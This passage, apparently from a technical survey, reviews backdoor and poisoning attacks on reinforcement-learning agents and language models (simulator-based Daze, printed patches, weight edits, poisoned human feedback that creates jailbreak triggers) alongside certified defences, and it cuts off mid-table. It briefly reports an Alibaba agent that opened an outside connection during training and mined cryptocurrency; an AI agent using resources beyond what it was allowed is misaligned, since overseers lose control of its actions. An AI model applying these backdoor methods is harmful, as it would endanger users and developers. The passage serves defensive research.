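*PolicyGuard* proves that triggered steps have higher average uncertainty than clean ones. The proof assumes that the model places triggered steps farther from its clean reference points, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also gives no bound on how much an attacker can reduce the agent's return.

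In two of the two-player games, Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker has a copy of the Gaussian process and adds noise to the agent's normal actions only until the uncertainty reaches its usual clean level. The attacker then tries to train the agent to take these altered actions after the trigger. The agent learned the backdoor only when more than 40% of the training was poisoned, and then its normal win rate fell sharply and the uncertainty rose well above the clean level. The experiment tested only one way of evading the detector and did not include the Atari games.

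## How much poisoning do certificates for trained policies cover?

A certificate guarantees that a policy's actions would stay the same, or that its return would stay above some number, after any tampering up to a stated amount. It is computed for one trained policy, unlike a theorem about a learning algorithm. The methods in this section need no linear value function or known features, so they work for neural networks. But they require many training runs or test episodes, and they cover only small amounts of tampering.

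### A vote among separately trained policies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, produced the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning on poisoned datasets. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the recorded episodes into parts. A fixed formula assigns each episode by its own content alone (in Atari games, by the sum of its pixel values), so changing one episode never moves another.
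2. Train one policy on each part, with any offline algorithm that chooses among discrete actions.
3. In use, let all the policies vote on each action and take the most popular one. A fixed order settles ties.

Adding or removing one episode affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Rewriting an episode counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another.

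Suppose 50 policies control the corridor robot. In square 3, 36 of them vote to go right and 14 to go left, and ties go to left. Each corrupted policy that switches from right to left narrows the lead by two. After ten switches, right still wins 26 to 24, but the eleventh produces a tie, which left wins. The certificate for this square therefore covers ten changes, meaning ten episodes added or removed, or five rewritten. It holds regardless of what the attacker writes in those episodes.

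Wu and colleagues certify the return by listing the actions that could win the vote in the current state after a given number of changes, following each action to the next state, and repeating. The guaranteed return is the lowest return on any branch. Even if every other square in the corridor tolerates 15 changes, an attacker who makes 11 can turn the robot back at square 3 every time, so the guaranteed return drops from 0.729 to 0. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with episode length.

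Pooling votes from several recent states can strengthen a close vote. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies are split three to three in the current state, so a single corrupted policy can change the action. Over the last seven states, the policies voted 36 to 6 for one of the two actions, and this pooled vote survives two corrupted policies even if both reverse all their votes. Pooling helped in Freeway, an Atari game where the player crosses a road mostly by walking forward. In Breakout, where the paddle often has to change direction, pooling over four states cut the average return from 60 to 15.

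The table gives results for deep Q-learning with 50 parts and no pooling. Highway is a driving simulation.

| Task | Clean return, one policy | Clean return, 50 voting policies | Changes tolerated, average over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

The Freeway dataset contains 121,892 episodes and the Breakout dataset 209,049, so these numbers are tiny fractions of the data. Even when all fifty voters agree, they can tolerate at most 25 changes, or 0.02% of the Freeway episodes. To withstand the rewriting of 1% of those episodes, an engineer would have to split the dataset into at least 4,876 parts, each with only about 25 episodes to learn from.

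The return certificates cover only short stretches of the Atari games. They cover 400 steps in Freeway, in which the agent scores 4 points on clean data, and 75 steps in Breakout, in which it scores 2. Voting also slows the agent down. An episode of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 seconds in Breakout with a version that chooses how many states to pool, compared with 2.5 and 2 seconds for a single policy.

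### Noise added during training

Liu and colleagues use noise instead of a split dataset in their multi-level certified defence. They borrow from differential privacy, a technique that hides whether a dataset contains a particular person's record. A record can only stay hidden if it has little effect on the result, which is also what a defence against poisoning needs. To protect against poisoned episodes, training repeats these steps:

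1. Draw a random sample of episodes.
2. For each one, train a copy of the network on that episode alone and note how its weights change.
3. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed length.
4. Average the changes, add Gaussian noise in proportion to that length, and apply the result to the network.

A second version limits the influence of single steps, for attackers who edit a stored dataset.

One altered episode can then change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor slightly above 1, apart from a small extra term. The factors multiply as more episodes are altered, and the same limit applies to the average return if returns cannot be negative. If the factor is 1.01, 70 altered episodes can at most halve the average return, because 1.01^70 is about 2, and 140 can at most reduce it to a quarter.

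The certificates for actions use the same reasoning. If 90% of policies trained this way turn right and 10% turn left, right is guaranteed to remain the more common choice until the combined factor reaches 3, when both shares could be 30%. At a factor of 1.01 per altered episode, this takes about 110 altered episodes. The user has to estimate the shares from a limited number of policies (Liu and colleagues trained 50), which lowers the number of altered episodes that can be certified. The method works with random environments, and its return certificates also work with continuous actions.

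More noise allows larger certificates but makes the agent perform worse. The table gives results for deep Q-learning, including COPA with 50 parts on the same games. The last column is an average over states, and a rewritten episode counts twice in COPA.

| Game | Training | Clean return | Altered episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | no noise | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
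| Freeway | noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | no noise | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout | noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The method of proof affects the size of the certificate as much as the noise does. These figures rely on Rényi differential privacy, which gives tighter bounds when noise is added over thousands of updates. With the more common form of privacy accounting, the certificate for Breakout at noise level 2 shrinks from 16.9 episodes to 0.08.

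Liu and colleagues report that performance in Freeway drops by no more than 50% with up to 7.17% of the episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The percentages differ by a factor of about 900, mostly because the datasets differ in size. Liu and colleagues used 976 Freeway episodes, so 7.17% is 70 of them. If the COPA figure refers to its original dataset of 121,892, then 0.008% is about ten. The corresponding numbers for Breakout are 75 (2.05% of 3,648) for Liu and colleagues and 16 (0.0075% of 209,049) for COPA. The newer method is still a clear improvement, especially as its return certificates cover whole games.

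### What a guaranteed half is worth

The 50% is relative to an agent given the same noisy training on clean data. In Freeway, the noisy training alone lowers the return from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, so the guaranteed half is about 8, or 40% of what an undefended agent earns on clean data. Liu and colleagues estimate the average return from 500 episodes, and allowing for sampling error lowers the guarantee further, by up to 8.7% of the maximum possible return.

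The guarantee also applies to the average return over repeated training runs. If poisoning made half of the runs produce a useless policy and left the other half unharmed, the average would still meet the guarantee. A user who trains a single policy therefore has no assurance about that policy. Even if every policy kept half its return, that might be acceptable in a game but not in a car, where losing the other half could mean crashes.

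If the data may already be poisoned, the user can test the agent in a clean environment. If it scores 8, the theorem shows only that an agent trained on clean data would have scored at most about 16. The certificate is more useful for deciding how much untrusted data to accept. A user with about a thousand trusted episodes could use it to work out how much harm adding 70 untrusted ones might do.

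Actual attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. On Half-Cheetah, Liu and colleagues trained agents with a noise level of 2, which lowered the clean return from 96.5 to 87.0. When they flipped the sign of every reward in 10% of the 2,000 episodes, the average return was 68.5 and the guaranteed minimum was 48.8. At 20%, the average was 61.0 and the guaranteed minimum was 23.2. Random false rewards did less harm than flipped ones. The bound may be pessimistic, or the attacks may have been weak.

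### Noise added to observations

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify a trained policy against perturbed observations. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. If an attacker's change is small compared with this noise, the policy receives almost the same distribution of inputs with or without the attack.

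The certificate limits the total size of the perturbation, B. To compute B, square the change to every component of every observation in the episode, add up the squares and take the square root. If the agent reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any attack of size B it still does so with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the guarantee is 91% when B equals σ, 63% at 2σ and 25% at 3σ.

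The attacker may watch the whole episode and save its budget for the critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle. Earlier certificates guaranteed each action separately, so they guaranteed little about the return once a single action might change. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly the loss that the formula allows, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task.

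They tested the method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed return was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. The same was true of a shortened game of Pong that ends at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. In a full game, played to 21 goals, the certificate was vacuous. The formula allows for a perturbation in the first round that ruins all the later ones, although the rounds of Pong are nearly independent.

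A visible trigger is usually far too large for such a certificate. The patch in TrojDRL covered 3 × 3 pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning nine black pixels white in one frame gives B = √9 = 3, and showing the patch in 100 frames gives B = 30. With σ = 0.2, the patch in a single frame is 15 times σ, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. Raising the guarantee back to 91% for that single frame would require σ = 3, which is three times the difference between black and white, and that much noise would hide the game from the agent.

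The formula applies to any policy, including one with a backdoor, because it requires only the measured success rate without an attack. A trigger within the certified size cannot lower the return below the guarantee. Unlike projection onto a safe subspace, this protection depends only on the trigger's size, not its direction.

### Live training, large triggers and edits to every episode

The two poisoning certificates assume a fixed dataset. When an agent learns online, a falsified episode changes what the agent does next, so all later episodes may differ too. The damage is then no longer confined to one part of the data or one limited update. Training 50 agents on separate machines and letting them vote should help if an intruder breaks into a few machines, but the developer of a simulator that all 50 use could corrupt every agent.

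Policy smoothing works however the agent was trained, but it does not undo poisoning. If poisoned data have taught an agent to play badly, both its measured return and its certified return are low.

Large triggers are less of a problem for the poisoning certificates than for smoothing, because the action certificates hold for any observation, including one with a large sticker in it. If an attacker has made at most ten changes to the dataset, and the vote tolerates ten changes when the sticker is in view, then policies trained on the clean data would have voted for the same action, so the backdoor has not changed it. The user can check the vote at every step without knowing what the trigger looks like, and treat a narrow result as a warning. However, the certificate does not rule out that a policy trained on clean data may also react badly to a sticker it has never seen.

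The return guarantee in Liu and colleagues' theorem also holds in an environment where an attacker shows triggers. The poisoned agent would keep a certain share of the return a cleanly trained agent earns when shown the same triggers. The user cannot measure that return without knowing the triggers, so in practice the certificate covers only the clean environment.

Neither poisoning certificate covers an attacker who edits every episode. In COPA, such an attacker can corrupt every voter. Liu and colleagues' defence has one version that limits altered episodes and another that limits altered steps. The step limit is about ten times the episode limit, which in Freeway would be roughly 700 of two million steps, or 0.035%. Changing one step in each of the 976 episodes would exceed it. The CS-GBA backdoor needs 5% of the records, which would be 100,000 steps in a dataset of this size, and tests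 of uncertified offline methods often corrupt 30%. Policy smoothing does cover an attacker who interferes with every episode while the policy is in use, provided the perturbation in each episode stays within B.

### Certificates published in 2026

*When Can You Poison Rewards?*, a recent paper, assesses the environment instead of the policy. It tests whether reward poisoning can succeed in a linear MDP, and extends the test to real environments by learning features that make them approximately linear. On these approximations, the test accurately predicted whether poisoning would succeed in the original environment. This could help an engineer judge how exposed a task is.

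*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies against poisoned training data combined with a trigger at test time, but only for image classifiers. Rose and Oprea train many classifiers, each on a small random selection of the images with noise added. They also add noise to the image to be classified, then average the predictions of all the classifiers. If 2% of the training images are poisoned, a selection of 50 contains only one poisoned image on average. The noise hides part of what the attacker changed.

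On a simple task with two kinds of handwritten digit, the method guaranteed the correct answer for over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images were poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set could guarantee almost nothing once more than 0.5% were poisoned. In these tests, the attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by a total size of at most 1, measured the same way as B. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for the digits and 1,000 for small colour photographs. An engineer who wanted a similar certificate for an agent might have to train thousands of policies, and would need to allow for a trigger that stays in view for many steps.

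## Which attacks never touch the data that the theorems protect?

The theorems assume a limit on how much training data an attacker may alter, and they assume that the learner runs exactly the algorithm in the proof. An attacker who edits the finished weights alters no training data, so the corruption budget C is 0. The bound still holds for the policy that the algorithm produced, but it doesn't cover the edited policy that is deployed.

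### Entry points and theorems

Most theorems cover false rewards, or false rewards and transitions together, but a few cover other parts of the pipeline. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves near-optimal regret for a central learner that gets its experience from many machines, even if a fixed fraction of them send arbitrary data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, study an agent whose chosen action is replaced, with a fixed probability, by an adversary's. Their algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case return, and its regret is of the lowest possible order.

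An adversary who can choose which actions to replace is more dangerous. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants the agent to learn a target policy. The attacker does nothing when the agent's action is close to the target policy's, and otherwise substitutes the worst available action. Deviating from the target then appears to bring low reward, so a learner with low regret soon stops doing it. If the attacker knows the environment and the learner's regret over T steps grows as √T, the number of replaced actions also grows as √T, which is about 1,000 in a million steps, ignoring constants.

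The regret bound of Wei and colleagues does not rule this out. Their C is the sum, over episodes, of the largest change to the environment's rules for any state and action, even one that the agent never tries. The attacker's rule applies in every episode, so C can reach the number of episodes even if the attacker rarely has to intervene.

| Entry point | Closest guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
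| Simulator transitions | regret bounds of Lykouris and colleagues and Wei and colleagues | changes in most episodes, backdoors |
| Observations in training | the same bounds, if they count as false states | triggers absent from clean data |
| Actions | the 2023 theorem of Liu and colleagues | an attacker who picks the moment |
| Rewards | nearly all corruption theorems | neural networks, backdoors |
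| Stored data | offline theorems, certificates from voting or noisy training | edits to more than a small share |
| Machines that gather experience | *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* | a malicious simulator that all of them use |
| Starting checkpoint | none | the backdoor is there before learning starts |
| Training code | none | the code can bypass the robust algorithm |
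| Saved weights | none | the edit comes after learning |
| Camera view in use | policy smoothing by Kumar and colleagues | patches large enough to see |

### A simulator that never changes a reward

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun and colleagues) presents Daze, an attack by a simulator's developer who has no access to the rewards. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, training continues normally. If it doesn't, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. Random behaviour earns less in almost any task, so the agent learns from its true rewards to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

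Suppose the sticker appears when the corridor robot is in square 3, where the value is 0.9, and the target action is left. If the robot chooses left, the simulator moves it right as usual, and the return is still 0.9. If the robot chooses right, the simulator moves it at random. Even one random step lowers the average return to 0.9 × (0.81 + 1)/2, or about 0.81. The robot therefore learns to choose left when it sees the sticker, and in the real corridor it would turn back.

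Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy optimal in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present (Theorem 1) and is also optimal in the clean environment (Theorem 2), so its suboptimality gap there is zero. The proofs assume that acting at random is never optimal and that the trigger never occurs in clean observations.

Theorems about false rewards don't cover this attack, because each reward is the correct one for what happened in the simulator. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* measures corruption in rewards and transitions separately, so its bound would at least account for the attack. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) also covers altered transitions, for agents that learn a model of their environment. But the amount of tampering is a problem for bounds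 that count corrupted episodes. In the Atari tests, the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps, which would affect 95% of episodes if each had 1,000 steps.

With PPO on four Atari games, the attack success rate was 97.6% to 99.9%, and the clean return was at least 94% of an unpoisoned agent's. On three MuJoCo tasks, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the success rate was 92.4% to 98.5%. SleeperNets reached at most 7.5% on these tasks and TrojDRL at most 65.5%, although both could falsify rewards. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt these two attacks to continuous actions, so better adaptations may exist. The MuJoCo trigger was an extra input in the observation, which an engineer might notice.

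The researchers then trained two robots with depth cameras in simulators that closely resembled the real test rooms, and transferred the policies to hardware. The trigger was a foam cross hanging from the ceiling. It made a robot that normally waited at a crossing drive into another robot, and it made a robot waiter turn sharply, hit a wall and drop the ball it was carrying. The hardware evidence consists of videos and recorded speeds. The success rates for these robots, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation.

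### Printed patches on a TurtleBot3

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured attack success rates on a real TurtleBot3, a robot that steers by a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor but cannot control the laser readings, which differ on every run. Their attack, DGBA, therefore trains the policy on many patches generated by a diffusion model, varying their size, their brightness and how much of each is covered. They did all the training in a simulator, then printed a patch and tested the trained policy on the robot.

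| Attack on PPO | Reached the goal, no patch | Target behaviour, patch in view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

DGBA's success rate fell the most, to 43.4%, when it used a single fixed pattern instead of varied patches. Without the changes in appearance, the rate was 56.7%.

Both the navigation skill and the backdoor carried over from simulation to the robot without further training. Huang and colleagues give no success rates for the simulator, so the loss in transfer is unknown. SleeperNets had succeeded 100% of the time in its inventors' simulated tasks, but those tasks differed from the TurtleBot3 task in other ways besides being simulated.

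Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add patches to a small share of the training images. But their algorithm also updates the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control of the training code. No theorem about poisoned data covers such an update. Policy smoothing would not stop the patch at deployment either, because the patch fills 16 × 16 pixels and even TrojDRL's 3 × 3 patch was too large to certify.

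### Tainted code and edited weights

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues attack the software around the learner. Their TrojanentRL attack uses a tainted buffer that falsifies rewards and observations as it stores the agent's experience. It alters at most 0.025% of the samples, so a theorem about poisoned data could cover it if the buffer did nothing else. But malicious code inside the training program could just as easily switch off a robust filter. InfrectroRL edits a trained network, creating a narrow path that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then forces the target action.

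Vyas and colleagues tested both on six Atari games. Each cell gives TrojanentRL first, then InfrectroRL.

| Game | Clean return kept | Return lost with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 99% |
| Breakout | 98% / 100% | 41% / 99% | 30% / 100% |
| Q\*bert | 90% / 85% | 71% / 100% | 31% / 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% / 100% | 78% / 73% | 23% / 100% |
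| Seaquest | 76% / 87% | 99% / 98% | 97% / 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91% / 94% | 92% / 76% | 100% / 100% |

TrojanentRL's low success rates in three games may be partly due to the implementation. TrojDRL, which tampers with the data in a similar way, had a success rate of only 27% on Breakout in the same tests, although the original TrojDRL paper reported at least 99%.

Only InfrectroRL was tested against defences, BIRD and SHINE, which look for the trigger and retrain the agent. With the trigger present on Breakout, SHINE restored a TrojDRL agent's return to 330 but left the InfrectroRL agent at 5. With BIRD, the returns were 275 and 17. On Space Invaders, where a normal agent scores about 600, the InfrectroRL agent partly recovered, to 190 with SHINE and 264 with BIRD. Retraining would not remove TrojanentRL either, unless somebody also replaced the tainted buffer.

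They also prove a bound on how much the weight edit changes the clean return for a network with one hidden layer. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, one term of the bound is 200·B/σ, where B measures the influence of the removed connections and σ measures the randomness of the actions. Since the return cannot exceed 100, the bound is vacuous unless B is less than half of σ. Long horizons weaken this bound, as they do the robustness guarantees for defenses.

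Defences that use optimisation to search the network also miss the hard-coded attacks that Guo and Huang tested, because the malicious behaviour is in a separate program.

### A backdoor that clean training strengthens

Some tampering happens before reinforcement learning begins. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats the base model as a separate entry point for attacks, because later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that such training can even strengthen one. They poisoned an earlier training stage to teach a language model to send questions to a server the attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The data, rewards and code for reinforcement learning were all clean, but the server gave correct answers, which earned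 more reward than the model's own attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model contacted the server on 40% to 98% of training questions and 13% to 30% of new ones.

A regret bound offers no protection, because contacting the server actually earns more reward. A better learner might start doing it sooner. But the attack failed from a more weakly poisoned starting point, where 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

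### How much access is realistic?

Researchers who design attacks often call each other's assumptions unrealistic. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and two colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the training machine, but they object that BadRL also needs full access to the victim's environment, which a company would probably keep private. In the later Daze paper, the same three and another colleague call direct access to the training machine's memory "unrealistically invasive". *Fox in the Henhouse* argues that an attacker with the access that earlier attacks assume would have no need to attack.

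An attacker who controls the training machine can replace the weights file. They might still choose to poison the data, because the official training run then produces the corrupted weights, which pass any check that compares the weights file with that run's output. But a theorem about poisoned data is most relevant to attackers who can only supply data.

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* is a training opponent that usually plays to win. Occasionally it makes a particular sequence of moves, and if the victim responds with the target actions, it starts losing on purpose. The attack doesn't falsify any observations or rewards. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack success rate peaked above 90%, and the attack cut the victim's return by 80%. To apply a corruption theorem, an engineer would first have to decide what the clean environment is, because the opponent is part of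 the environment.

### What ordinary security can do

Ordinary security measures help at several entry points that no theorem covers. Signed code with fixed version numbers makes it harder to swap in a tainted buffer. Signed weights let a user check that a file is the one its publisher released, which would expose a later InfrectroRL edit. Neither helps if the publisher is the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an outside trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that the user cannot detect.

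A customer who rents computers for training can look for backdoors by repeating some training steps on several clouds and comparing the updates. Jia and Wyllie (2025) tested this method on supervised learning in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. When half of the providers inserted backdoors of their own, it identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. In reinforcement learning, however, providers who all used the same malicious simulator could produce matching updates.

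Rathbun and colleagues recommend defending against Daze by using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code engineers can inspect. They warn that inspection can miss the attack, because engineers often deliberately add random actions and image noise to simulators to prepare agents for the real world. Engineers could also check for the attack by replaying the same states and actions in a second simulator, with this randomness switched off.

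Isolating training limits who can edit stored data, and blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the attack by Lai and colleagues. Lai and colleagues also cite a case with no attacker, in which an Alibaba agent opened an outside connection during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The cloud firewall detected this after the training monitors had missed it. None of these measures stops someone from laying a printed patch on the floor, though they can make it harder to plant the backdoor that the patch triggers.

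The attacks on agents described here are all laboratory demonstrations. The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite concern general software: a malicious package that replaced PyTorch's torchtriton component, a weakness in how Hugging Face handled renamed accounts, and a backdoor in the xz compression library. One of xz's maintainers put the backdoor in an official release, so checking the signature would not have exposed it.

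## Do guarantees for learning from human preferences protect language models?

The annotators who rate a chatbot's answers supply data but cannot edit the training code or the weights, so theorems about poisoned data fit them better than they fit most other attackers. Since 2024, theorists have proved such theorems for learning from human comparisons, but the proofs cover linear models, and the accompanying experiments do not include deliberate poisoning of a full language model.

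### How comparisons become a policy

A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators next compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that explains these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability

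σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

and r is the score. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. The language model is the policy, and an algorithm such as PPO updates it to maximise

average score − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

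Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy's answer probabilities directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the annotators with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the program against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

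### A theorem for altered comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who inspects a dataset of comparisons and rewrites a share ε of them, including the answers. Its simplest algorithm fits reward weights to the comparisons, keeps the share 1 − ε that these weights explain best, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. It then passes the estimated rewards to the robust offline algorithm of Zhang and colleagues.

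The theorem assumes that:

- the environment is a linear MDP with d known features;
- uncorrupted choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- the clean comparisons cover every direction of the feature space, with a coverage ξ of at least 5ε;
- the learner knows ε and has enough data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is then at most of order

(H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε · exp(2L + √ln(1/(2δε))),

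where L limits the length of an episode's feature vector. With weaker coverage, the gap grows as √ε or ε^(1/4).

The exponential factor arises because a one-sided vote gives little information about the scores. If one answer's score leads by 1, flipping 1% of the choices lowers the estimated lead to 0.95. If it leads by 5, annotators prefer that answer 99.3% of the time, and flipping 1% of the choices lowers the estimated lead to 4.1.

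Treating a whole answer as one action, so that H is 1, and limiting feature vectors to length 1 both favor the bound. Suppose the features are the 4,096 outputs of the last hidden layer in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The squared difference between two feature vectors is at most 4, and it is spread over 4,096 directions, so ξ cannot exceed 4/4,096. The condition ξ ≥ 5ε then excludes any ε above about 0.02%. With hidden constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is vacuous unless ε is at most about one comparison in 170,000.

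Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents with separate preferences. It bounds how much the agents could gain by each changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With full coverage, the bound is of order ε and contains a factor of e^H. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, the bound is of order √ε. Nika and colleagues assume linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust way to fit more general rewards to comparisons.

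### Robust versions of direct preference optimisation

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with a known probability ε. Their method computes the DPO loss twice for each comparison, once as recorded (ℓ) and once with the answers swapped (ℓ′), and minimises

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′)/(1 − 2ε).

On average, this loss equals the loss on the true labels. For a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of known features, the gap is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and ε is the fraction of labels flipped. If 30% of the labels flip, the bound grows by a factor of 2.5, and offsetting that takes 6.25 times as much data.

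More data can remove the loss entirely when errors are random, because they cancel out, but an attacker can make errors that all push the model in the same direction. Someone planting a backdoor flips every comparison that contains the trigger. If these make up 1% of the data, the average flip rate is 1%, but the rate among triggered prompts is 100%, so a correction for the average barely affects them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes this case better by letting the flip probability depend on the example. Even a method called robust can fail a formal test of robustness. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves this for Dr. DPO, another variant, in which a flipped comparison keeps its influence even when the model is almost certain that the label is wrong.

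Random flips have also been tested on real language models. Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews and Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and found that their method withstood flips better than ordinary DPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained by ordinary DPO with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. Giving suspicious training comparisons less weight raised the average win rate to 54.1%. This method caught only about 30% of the flips, wrongly flagged 11–13% of the clean labels, and beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped, so part of its advantage may come from something other than finding flips.

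*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) deals with deliberately flipped preference labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The defender can therefore calculate in advance which K comparisons could do the most harm if flipped, and delete them without knowing which ones the attacker changed. The theorem limits how far the resulting policy can drift from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, but only if the attacker flips no more than K labels.

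Deleting comparisons helps if a few have an unusually large effect. If all have the same effect and the attacker flips 30%, the flips can shift the ordinary DPO gradient by at most 0.3 times the largest possible gradient from one comparison. After deletion, the theorem's explicit bound on the shift is 1.03 times that largest gradient, because the defence has also deleted 30% of the data.

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons but trained only a linear model on 384 features from a fixed sentence encoder. When the attacker flipped the 30% of labels with the largest effect, deletion cut divergence from the clean policy to 0.018, down from 0.155. Against an attacker aiming at a particular policy, most of the protection came from an added penalty on large weight changes. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding deletion lowered it to 0.118. Yang and colleagues also tried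 small nonlinear policies but left guarantees for them to future work.

### Poisoned comparisons in real language models

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the model to refuse harmful requests unless the word is present. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

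Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the secret word, the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to 43%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%. But the backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or 3% if PPO made two passes over the data or the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic. Model size made no clear difference.

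Rando and Tramèr attribute this resistance partly to the attacker's limited access. During PPO, the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls only the prompts. Their pipeline had no quality checks, and they tested no defence. Theoretical work also suggests that limited access makes preference poisoning harder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 analysis showing that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

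DPO appears easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites one attack that planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, and another that evaded conventional defences after flipping only 0.3% of the labels. But the result depends on the model and the behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI. After DPO, a Pythia and a Qwen model ranked the attacker's answer higher in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, respectively, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. DPO can make one answer more likely than another while both remain improbable.

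Attackers can also poison more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the later comparisons, or both. They used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The table gives results for the smallest model.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Last stage | Attack success |
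|---|---|---|---|
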